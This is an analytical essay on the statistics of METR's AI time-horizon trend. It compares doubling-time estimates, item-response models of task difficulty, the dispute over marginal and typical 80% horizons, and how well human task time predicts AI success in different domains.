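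The cancellation is also incomplete in practice. For each task, Kwa and colleagues compared a model's success rate with the rate predicted from its horizon and the task's length. If a task is unusually hard for every model, all of them fall short of their predicted rates. The differences between actual and predicted rates had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, so models share some of the unexplained difficulty but far from all of it. If the errors in two models' horizons had the same correlation, the error in the gap between them would be only about 21% smaller than if the errors were uncorrelated.

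The true correlation may be higher than 0.38, because chance variation between attempts lowers the figure, and including pairs with very different abilities may lower it too. A trend through a dozen models is also more reliable than a comparison of two, because errors specific to each model partly average out. But the long rise in horizons since 2019 contributes at least as much to the slope's precision as the cancellation of shared errors does.

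### A slope estimated from AI results

METR's trend relies on human time to rank tasks by difficulty. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, ranked them by how AI systems performed. They used an item response model, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. A task that only the strongest systems pass counts as hard, however quickly a person could do it. The probability that a system passes a task is

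p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

Liu and colleagues fitted this model to results on METR's original 170 tasks and on four other test collections, which cover software repairs, machine learning competitions, cybersecurity challenges and professional work in 44 occupations. The difficulty estimates did not depend much on complete results. When they deleted 70% of the results and refitted the model, the new estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the old ones.

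An item response model has no natural unit of ability, so the researchers used METR's human completion times to convert its scale into hours. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with estimated difficulty, which explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. The researchers then converted the ability of the best system in each two-month period to human time and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, with a similar pace at 80%.

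BRIDGE also supports Kwa's advice to trust the trend over individual scores. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, built a similar model with a different mix of tests. Its model ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, while Liu and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead, but the two growth trends were broadly consistent.

BRIDGE still depends partly on METR. Its data include METR's tasks, and it uses METR's human times to convert ability into hours. One unit of ability corresponds to about 1.18 doublings of human time, so a six-month doubling time means ability rose by about 1.7 units a year. A 10% error in the conversion would change the doubling time by about 10%.

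The difficulty spread affects this conversion too. Liu and colleagues predicted human time from difficulty, but a horizon in METR's sense requires the reverse, predicting the average difficulty of tasks from their length. Because difficulty and time are imperfectly correlated, the slopes of the two regressions differ by a factor of 0.81, the share of variance explained. If the relationship is linear throughout, the reverse regression would shorten the doubling time from six months to about five. BRIDGE is good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially at roughly METR's pace, but it can't establish the doubling time to within a month.

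### Errors that depend on task length

An error in the recorded task times doesn't change the slope if it affects all tasks equally, but it can if it affects short and long tasks differently. In METR's note, Kwa argues that even an uneven error would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the recorded times were accurate for the shortest tasks and double the true values for the longest, the measured rise would be off by one doubling in 13, or about 8%.

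He makes a similar point about GPT-2, the oldest model in the fit, saying it doesn't matter whether its horizon was 0.5 seconds or three seconds. For a line drawn only through GPT-2 and o3, the choice would change the slope by about a fifth. A fit to all the models is less sensitive, but the oldest ones still influence it considerably because there are so few of them.

Over shorter periods, such errors can be much more serious. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs for which other people had estimated how long a human would take. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, both released in 2024, the horizon rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes (2.6 doublings) on METR's tasks and from 50 seconds to 51 minutes (5.9 doublings) on SWE-bench Verified. They estimated a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024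 models on METR's own tasks.

The trend was probably too steep because the estimates for the easiest repairs were too low. Annotators had estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would take. When METR's contractors tried four repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weaker systems mostly pass easy tasks, so underestimating how long those tasks take made these systems' horizons too short.

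Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could have the same effect on METR's recent trend. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the point that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That rise of 2.4 doublings implies a doubling time of about 113 days. If overestimated task lengths had doubled the second figure, the true rise would be 1.4 doublings and the doubling time about 194 days, nearly the same as the long-run pace.

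METR's enlargement of the suite that month shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the trend. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes the change in the trend to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones, though the two fits don't cover exactly the same models because it re-estimated only some of them. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

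The new doubling time lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR points out, that interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. A one-fifth drop in the doubling time is a large change when only some of the tasks were replaced. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because the three oldest models kept their old scores.

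A smaller distortion came from a faulty setting in the fitting procedure, which METR corrected in March 2026. According to METR's review, the setting tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made the trend look steeper. A 20% reduction at the recent end is only 0.3 doublings, which is negligible across the whole trend but about 5% of a rise of six doublings.

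### How the starting year changes the date

The choice of period matters much more than these effects. The table below starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and extrapolates using each of the three doubling times in METR's January 2026 table. Reaching a horizon of one working month takes five doublings from that starting point, and reaching 125 years takes 15.5.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Date for one working month | Date for 125 years |
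|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | March 2034 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | June 2031 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | September 2029 |

The shared starting point isolates the effect of the slope, but it makes every date depend on a single model's horizon. It also puts the top row a year earlier than the paper's central estimate of mid-2029, because the long-run line passes below the newest models. The March correction could delay each date by up to about a third of a doubling time.

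Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 brings the one-month date forward by 17 months and the 125-year date by four and a half years. Widening the difficulty spread from one doubling to 2.23, as in the earlier example, would delay the 80% date for either threshold by anywhere from two and a half months on the fastest trend to five and a half on the slowest. For 80% success, choosing the right period therefore matters more than measuring the spread exactly. At 99% success, the same change in spread would delay the dates by 7 to 15 months, which is close to the effect of the starting year on the one-month date but far smaller than its effect on the 125-year date.

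Forecasters can't choose which period to extend on statistical grounds alone. A longer period makes the slope less sensitive to errors at either end, but it includes years when developers built AI systems differently. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth since 2024 may have been faster because developers began training models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding them for successful outcomes. If those gains were a one-time boost, growth should slow once developers have exhausted them, but the recent pace could last if the training keeps improving. Kwa and colleagues thought this training would more likely than not raise the growth rate, but expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat.

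Results since 2025 have run ahead of the long-run trend line. A line that doubles every 207 days and reaches one working month in mid-2029 puts the time horizon at about 2.6 hours in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured that model at just under 12 hours, a level the line would not reach until about 15 months later. Even METR's lower estimate, which leaves out the publicly available tasks, was about ten months ahead of the line. Some of the gap comes from the enlarged task suite, which gave several recent models longer horizons than the old suite did. One measurement with a wide margin of error can't prove that the trend has changed, but it suggests that the original central date is too late.

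These newer results have barely changed the long-run doubling time. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts METR's published results, reports that METR's fit with data up to April 2026 has a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. A few models well above the line change a fit that reaches back to 2019 only slightly, so the long-run figure would have stayed fairly stable even if progress had permanently sped up in 2024. Its stability is therefore weak evidence that the old pace still holds.

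## The case for modelling difficulty spread explicitly

Extending METR's trend as measured works only if its level is roughly right. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks that take humans the same time, and concluded that METR's time horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, correcting it would delay every 80% threshold date by about 14 months. Other analyses support his view that difficulty varies widely, but they do not support the tenfold correction.

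### A separate difficulty for each task

METR's success curve treats all tasks of equal human time as equally hard. Moss instead used the same kind of item response model as Liu and colleagues, which estimates the difficulty of each task from the test results. The chance that an AI passes a task is

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If a is low, even a much stronger AI still fails fairly often.

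Moss then linked difficulty to human time:

b = c + k·ln t + r

Here t is the task's human time, and c and k are constants shared by all tasks. The residual r is the part of a task's difficulty that its human time does not explain. Moss assumed that the residuals follow a normal distribution around zero.

Finally, he linked ability to the AI's release date:

θ = g(date) + v

The function g is the growth path, and v lets an AI be stronger or weaker than others released at the same time. Moss tried several growth paths, the simplest of which is a straight line. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, a steady rise in ability makes the horizon grow exponentially.

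Moss estimated all these quantities at once with a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it to those that fit the test results. Unlike METR's two-stage method, this carries the uncertainty about each AI directly into the trend. It also uses every AI's results to estimate each task's difficulty. If strong systems keep failing a ten-minute task, its estimated difficulty rises, and a weak system's failure on it then lowers that system's estimated ability by less.

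METR considers these changes reasonable, but in its March 2026 review it left out models with a separate difficulty or discrimination for each task because it had not yet explored them thoroughly enough to present results. It thought these more complex models were relatively unlikely to move its estimates outside their confidence intervals.

### How much tasks of equal length differ

The residuals in Moss's fit had a standard deviation of 1.51. The difficulty scale has no natural unit, so this number is easier to interpret when converted to human time. A task with residual r is as hard as an average task e^(r/k) times as long. Moss reports that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 4.7 in task length, which implies that k is about 0.97, and that two correspond to a factor of about 23.

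A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than the average one-hour task is as hard for an AI as an average 4.7-hour task, and one that is one standard deviation easier is as hard as an average 13-minute task. About a third of one-hour tasks would fall outside that range. The earlier examples use a difficulty spread of 2.23 because a factor of 4.7 is 2.23 doublings.

Moss also checked whether difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He saw little curvature, apart from a cluster of very short tasks that were easier than the line predicted. Liu and colleagues also found a linear relationship, in a wider collection of tasks. But when Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend, they found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems.

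A straight-line fit counts such a bend as scatter, along with errors in the recorded human times. The factor of 4.7 therefore includes all the variation in difficulty that recorded time doesn't predict, and may overstate how much tasks of equal length really differ.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

A model like Moss's can give a typical 80% horizon, for a task of average difficulty, or a marginal one, for a task drawn at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than equally unusual easy tasks raise it.

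Moss's forecasts show how strong this effect should be. On an exponential growth path, his 80% dates typically come five months after his 50% dates. That gap is about 1.2 doublings, which implies run-to-run noise of about 1.4 doublings. Suppose an AI with that noise has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty. Its chance falls to about 22% on a task of the same length that is one standard deviation harder, but rises only to 98% on one that is one standard deviation easier. Across all tasks of that length, it passes about 67%, so it would need shorter tasks to pass 80%.

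Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice. Someone who gives an AI a new task seldom knows whether the task is unusually hard for its length, and averaging over tasks accounts for this uncertainty. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its March review, agreed.

They disagreed about the size of the gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss thought METR's method measured roughly the typical horizon, so he concluded that it ignored the hard tasks and greatly overstated what the model could do reliably.

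He estimated the marginal 80% horizon of the best systems at roughly six minutes. He admitted that this sounded short, since he was used to AI systems completing longer tasks on the first try, but he found it believable because in his experience it usually takes a few rounds to get the context and subtler intentions of a request right. This is a good reason to expect failures in everyday work, but a weaker reason to expect them on METR's tasks, which come with written instructions and an automatic scorer.

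### Whether METR's curve already includes the spread

Thomas Kwa of METR replied in the comments on Moss's post that METR's method is closer to marginal. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. Suppose the suite has ten one-hour tasks, and an AI always passes seven and always fails three. All ten have the same human time, so the curve gives them the same predicted pass rate. Fitting pulls that rate towards the overall pass rate of 70%, which is the AI's chance of passing one of the ten chosen at random. To calculate a typical horizon, METR would need to know the average difficulty of one-hour tasks, and Kwa pointed out that it never estimates this.

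Barry agreed that METR's fitted curve needs no further correction because the spread already flattens it. He added that if discrimination varies by task, an analyst also has to average over that variation before reporting a marginal horizon, but METR's model has no such variation.

Moss conceded that he was wrong to call METR's horizon typical. He still doubted that it was marginal, because a marginal horizon requires averaging over the residuals and METR never does this. He thought it might be neither. Barry replied that they largely agreed, and that METR's method gets close to the marginal horizon without the averaging. The summary of Moss's updated post still says that METR's horizon is typical.

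Moss's remaining doubt is reasonable, because METR's curve has a fixed shape and only two adjustable numbers. If average success falls with task length in some other way, the curve's 80% point could be wrong. In its March review, METR tested this by fitting curves with other shapes and curves with no fixed shape. One of these, local regression, estimates the pass rate at each length mainly from tasks of similar length. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from METR's standard curve. If the standard curve overstated the horizon tenfold, local regression should have given a figure closer to seven minutes.

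This comparison is imperfect because each local estimate used half of the data and so smoothed over a wide range of task lengths. But across all the methods METR considered reasonable, the 80% horizons differed by only about a factor of two for Opus 4.6, and by less for most other systems. Most of the alternatives also made recent 80% horizons longer. METR's standard curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which make it shallower and lower the 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

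Nguyen and Fithian carried out the averaging that Moss found missing. For the strongest systems, the resulting success curve nearly matches a simple logistic curve fitted directly to passes and failures. Their logistic curve uses one β for all systems, which for Opus 4.6 lengthens the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 96. That difference is small compared with a factor of ten. The two methods differ more for systems with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but mainly because difficulty stays roughly flat across tasks of those lengths.

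Barry had also built a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each task and used it to calculate marginal horizons. For recent leading systems, his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. This is only weak evidence that METR's figures are too low, because Barry used the older, smaller suite, attributed part of the increase to how he selected the data, and found that most of his results lay within the range of uncertainty. But it shows that averaging over the spread of difficulty doesn't necessarily shorten METR's horizons.

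Kwa expected a modest increase for a different reason. Errors in human times make METR's curve shallower than it should be, so a model that corrected for them would give a marginal 80% horizon somewhat longer than METR's, and a typical horizon longer still.

### How large the gap should be

Moss's own estimate of the spread limits how far apart his two horizons can be. With normal distributions, the gap in doublings at 80% success is

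0.84·(√(s² + σ²) − s)

where σ is now the difficulty spread and s is the run-to-run noise. The gap is largest when s is zero, and then it equals 0.84σ. For a spread of 2.23 doublings, this gives 1.88 doublings, a factor of 3.7. But Moss's two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26. To produce that gap with a normal distribution, a task one standard deviation harder than average would have to be as hard as an average task at least 49 times as long.

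Moss's dates imply run-to-run noise of 1.4 doublings. With that much noise, the expected gap is only about one doubling, or a factor of two. The table applies this gap to his typical horizons. Its second row uses approximate figures for the newest system in the first version of Moss's post. Kwa read these figures from the post and thought the system was Claude Opus 4.5.

| 80% horizon | Typical (Moss) | Marginal (Moss) | Marginal, recalculated from his spread | METR |
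|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes | about 10 minutes, at least 6 | about 15 minutes |
| Newest system in the first version | 110 minutes | 5 minutes | about 50 minutes, at least 30 | 42 minutes |

The recalculated marginal horizons are within a factor of 1.5 of METR's. By the same numbers, the marginal 80% horizon should be about 4.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues measured. Moss's spread is therefore about the same as the spread already in METR's curve.

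The excess also appears beyond those two systems, in Moss's forecasts. On an exponential growth path, his marginal 80% dates come 20 months after his typical ones, whether the threshold is one working month or 125 years. The delays are equal, as the derivation predicts for a constant spread. But 20 months is about 4.7 doublings, again a factor of roughly 25, whereas the expected gap would delay the dates by only four or five months.

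Barry suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it included estimated tasks, whose human times are especially uncertain. Barry had left these tasks out when calculating horizons. This could explain part of the difference between their results, but not the excess, because the limit of 3.7 already allows for the full spread Moss found.

Moss's explanation was the scatter in task difficulty. He argued that a sizable proportion of tasks are as hard as average tasks 22 times longer. But in a normal distribution, only about one task in 44 is that hard. Hard tasks alone could produce his marginal horizons only if about a fifth of all tasks were as hard as average tasks roughly 60 times longer.

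Discrimination is another candidate, since it varies by task in Moss's model. If a task has very low discrimination, an AI's chance of success stays close to 50% however short the task is. With enough such tasks, the AI's average success rate reaches 80% only at very short lengths, however narrow the spread in difficulty.

At the length of Moss's marginal 80% horizon, an AI should fail only 1–2% of tasks with ordinary discrimination. Nearly 40% of tasks would have to be pure coin tosses to bring the overall failure rate up to 20%. An AI that attempts such a task eight times will almost always succeed on some attempts and fail on others, but Nguyen and Fithian found mixed results in only 17% of cases.

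Varying discrimination could still explain the gap if Moss's calculation assumed far more variation than the tasks have. The calculation could also contain an error. Moss attributed the gap to the difficulty residuals alone, and his post does not describe how he treated discrimination when averaging over tasks. Readers therefore can't tell from the post whether discrimination explains the rest, though they should be able to check using his published code. If discrimination does explain the rest, the marginal horizons would depend on a pattern of near-random tasks that METR's results do not show.

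### What an explicit model adds

Moss is right that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for AI systems, and that anyone who models those differences has to average over them before reporting an 80% horizon. But his claim that METR's published horizons are ten times too long is wrong. Only a forecaster who starts from the typical horizon in a model like his needs to shorten it, by roughly half.

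Explicit modelling has not yet been shown to give better estimates of average success. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, including some that assess the 50% and 80% horizons. Their model with an explicit difficulty spread had a better average score than the simple logistic curve on all 12. But so did a model with no term for the spread, in which difficulty could rise unevenly with human time, so the improvement does not depend on modelling the spread.

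An explicit model of difficulty spread is more useful for questions that can't be answered with a single success curve, such as how much it helps to let an AI try again. At the 80% horizon, a single attempt fails 20% of the time. If the outcomes of repeated attempts were independent, a second attempt would succeed after 80% of those failures, leaving 4% of the tasks unsolved. With the spread Moss estimated and the noise his dates imply, a second attempt would succeed after only about 40% of the failures, leaving nearly 12% of the tasks unsolved, because many of the failures are on tasks that are unusually hard for the AI.

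Modelling the spread explicitly also lets a forecaster work out how a forecast changes if the work that defines a threshold is more varied than METR's suite. METR's β combines the difficulty spread with run-to-run noise, so a forecaster has to separate the two before widening the spread. The change is easy to make in a model like Moss's. Suppose that on month-long projects a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task eight times as long, instead of 4.7 times. The spread is then three doublings instead of 2.23, which shortens the marginal 80% horizon by just under 0.6 doublings and delays the one-month date by about two and a half months at Moss's doubling time.

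## The case that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty

METR's success curve and Moss's constant-spread model both assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that it rises unevenly. Human time can be an even less reliable measure outside METR's suite, because on some kinds of work it barely predicts whether an AI will succeed.

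### Converting time to difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian use the same kind of item response model as Moss, but with a single discrimination for all tasks. They build a task's difficulty, b, from three parts:

b = f(log2 t) + u + r

The function f gives the average difficulty of tasks that take a human time t. All tasks in a family share the term u, and each task has its own term r. The spread of both terms can change with task length.

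The conversion function is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end, and its shape is fitted to the data. Its main constraint is that it can never fall, so longer tasks cannot be easier on average. METR had tried splines too, but it fitted a separate one to each AI, and these splines predicted no better than the standard curve. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline for all 26 systems, which gave them far more data for each part of the curve.

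The difficulty spread a forecaster should use depends on whether the task's family is already in the suite. For a new task from an existing family, only r is unknown. For a task from a new family, the family term u is also unknown, so the spread is the square root of the sum of the two variances. Nearly all month-long projects would come from new families, so a forecast about them needs the larger spread.

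An AI's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, so Nguyen and Fithian also added a correlation between attempts beyond what the task's difficulty explains. If that correlation were 0.5, eight attempts would contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding tasks therefore improves the estimate of a horizon more than rerunning old ones does.

The agreement also affects what a threshold claim means. An AI with a 50% horizon of one working month would probably complete some month-long projects almost every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each.

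### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted conversion is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, apart from the nearly flat stretch mentioned earlier. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Much of the improvement in Nguyen and Fithian's predictions for unseen task families came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizons for these systems fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. But for most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The curves for the strongest systems hardly changed, so a forecast that starts from a recent horizon changes little.

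The flat stretch may come from how people spent their time on short tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's review of 50 recordings, which found that people spent 25–75% of their time on 5–15 minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varied from task to task regardless of difficulty, it would scramble the ranking of tasks by length and flatten the curve. If it were the same for every task, the curve would be steeper here, because the recorded times would understate the differences in actual work. The wide range METR found makes varying overhead a plausible explanation, though it doesn't cover tasks of 15 to 30 minutes.

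### What a bend does to a threshold date

If ability grows steadily, the time needed to reach a threshold T from a current horizon h is

months to threshold = (f(log2 T) − f(log2 h)) / g

where g is the ability gained per month, measured in units of difficulty. When f is a straight line, this reduces to the earlier formula, the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings to go. When f bends, some doublings take longer than others.

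The longest task in METR's suite takes about 30 hours. Suppose an AI has a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months. A horizon of one working month is then 3.8 doublings away, and 2.5 of those doublings are past the length of the longest task. The table shows what happens if the conversion between human time and difficulty changes slope at 30 hours.

| Difficulty added by each doubling beyond 30 hours | Time to one working month | Time to 125 years |
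|---|---|---|
| Half as much as before | 10 months | 31 months |
| The same as before | 15 months | 57 months |
| Twice as much as before | 25 months | 109 months |

Unlike a wider constant spread, a steeper conversion delays distant thresholds more than near ones.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that the nearly straight line continues for longer tasks. The conversion could turn flat or steep again, and a model that assumes a straight line would not reveal the change.

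### A steady trend in ability

The uneven scale affects METR's trend less than it might seem to. Nguyen and Fithian linearly rescaled the abilities from their model, without converting them into human time, to match the logarithms of METR's horizons. The match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996). Their own 50% horizons, which include the conversion, fitted METR's less closely.

The reason is METR's straight-line assumption. METR's method estimates an AI's ability well because it uses performance on all 228 tasks, and only some of them fall in the flat stretch. It then converts that ability to minutes as if the relationship were a straight line throughout. A label such as "15 minutes" may therefore misstate the task length even though the underlying ability estimate is about right. METR's exponential trend in horizons thus corresponds to a steady rise in ability.

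This supports the trend less than an independent measurement would, because both sets of numbers come from the same passes and failures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, found that even the share of tasks an AI passes nearly reproduces METR's result, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points in that share. Lewis notes that this is normal for tests of this kind when every system attempts every item, because the total score contains nearly all the information about ability.

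Lewis also suspects that the apparent acceleration in 2024 comes partly from how METR assembled its suite. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single steps that take seconds, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, steady progress could look faster once systems moved on to them. The close match with Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates doesn't rule this out, because their model gives all tasks the same discrimination. This is a conjecture, but it gives forecasters another reason to hesitate before extending only the post-2024 trend.

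A forecaster needs both a reliable trend in ability and an estimate of how much ability a month-long task requires to predict a threshold date. That estimate depends on the untested part of the conversion from human time to difficulty.

### How the relation varies across kinds of work

Few benchmarks record how long their tasks take people, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) therefore relied partly on estimates of those times to compare nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

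METR considered a time horizon meaningful only if task length predicted failure well enough. It excluded a benchmark if doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the AI systems. On METR's own software tasks, doubling the length raised the odds of failure by about 82% on average.

Video length was only weakly related to success on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip through a video, so its running time is a poor measure of how long a question takes to answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against measuring difficulty by video length than against measuring it by human time.

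On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict failure for the relatively weak GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did nearly as well on the longer questions as on the shorter ones, so a horizon estimated from such results isn't robust.

For benchmarks with only an overall score available, METR could not estimate how steeply success fell with task length, so it assumed the same slope as for its software tasks. Some of the similarity between domains therefore depends on this assumption, which does not hold for all work.

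In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a far weaker relation between human time and AI success on ordinary office and professional tasks. They started from a US government database of what people do in each occupation and kept the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. A language model wrote a realistic example of each task, and 41 AI systems answered the examples in text. Workers with experience in the occupation then rated the answers and estimated how long each task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The data cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings.

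On average, making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. The table converts this into the same terms as METR's results.

| Tasks | Rise in the odds of failure when length doubles | Success on tasks ten times longer, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, average AI system | 82% | 17% |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 28% | 40% |
| Personal care and service, the steepest of 22 job families | 12% | 50% |
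| All labour-market tasks | 8% | 53% |

Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero in 11 of the 22 job families, including law. By METR's rule, none of the families would have a meaningful time horizon.

When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope for their own data. This probably understates the difference, since METR's curves for individual AI systems are even steeper. They checked several explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope for METR's data. In their own data, the curves for individual AI systems were mostly no steeper than the overall curve. Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten their curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

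They think the nature of the tasks matters more. METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer, while theirs are more open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills. But the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, almost the same as the average, so the field of work alone can't explain the gap. The grading method may also explain part of it. Workers judged answers of up to 700 words by reading them, whereas METR's automatic scoring often runs the code. If faults in longer work are harder to spot by reading, the ratings would overstate how well AI systems do on long tasks.

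A flat curve also makes the doubling time misleading. Tasks twice as long are only slightly harder here, so an AI needs only a small gain in ability to double its horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than any of METR's estimates for its own suite. If success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the same improvement in success rates would give a doubling time of about 20 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report how success rates change over time.

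Reliability matters far more than length on such tasks. With their slope, the 80% horizon is 17 doublings below the 50% horizon, compared with 2.3 on METR's tasks. Even at 2.7 months per doubling, AI systems take almost four years to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI systems will complete most tasks like theirs with 88–97% success at a minimally acceptable quality, or 78–91% at a quality above an average worker's. They call these figures an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

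Computer use shows the opposite pattern. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests AI systems on 108 office and professional workflows, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose median task takes about two minutes. Completion rates also fell steeply with task length within the new set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and none of the systems compared completed a task longer than 163 minutes. The figures for each range of task lengths are rough because the set has only 108 tasks.

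The level of the horizon also differs greatly from METR's. If Opus 4.7 completes less than a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes, its 50% horizon on this kind of work is probably much shorter than 45 minutes. METR had put the earlier Opus 4.6 at nearly 12 hours on software tasks, at least 16 times as long. That is at least four doublings, so at four months per doubling, a threshold defined by this kind of computer use would come at least 16 months later than one defined by software tasks, even if AI improved at both kinds of work at the same pace.

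Part of the difference comes from scoring. *OSWORLD 2.0* checks an average of 27 points per task and counts a task as complete only if the AI gets all of them right. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, far above its completion rate. Strict scoring penalizes long tasks because they offer more chances to make a mistake. *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for AI systems.

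METR and Mertens et al. suggest similar reasons why the slope varies so much. When every step has to succeed, longer tasks fail much more often. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of 50-step tasks but less than 1% of 500-step tasks. A question about an hour-long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one, so the extra length has little effect on success. A month of real work contains both kinds of task, and a forecaster who uses METR's slope for all of it assumes that the whole month resembles a long chain of software steps.

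### Whether length is difficulty at all

A more basic objection is that difficulty cannot be expressed in hours. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. It makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult because they require physical effort, calculation, persuasion or a new idea, and the essay questions whether a single unit of time can compare them all.

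Lewis makes a related argument from the jump in horizon between Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (719 minutes). If capability were proportional to horizon, that one step would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to that person's ability. Steady gains in AI ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons. A task's length would also depend on whom METR timed. A two-hour task might have taken more able people one hour and less able people four.

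One reply to the essay compared METR's trend to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more computing power and data. Researchers found these laws by observation, and forecasters use them without a full theory of why they hold. By this argument, human time doesn't have to be the same thing as difficulty, as long as it predicts which tasks AI systems will fail. The essay's author accepts that an odd proxy can be useful, but thinks there is more evidence for scaling laws than for METR's trend.

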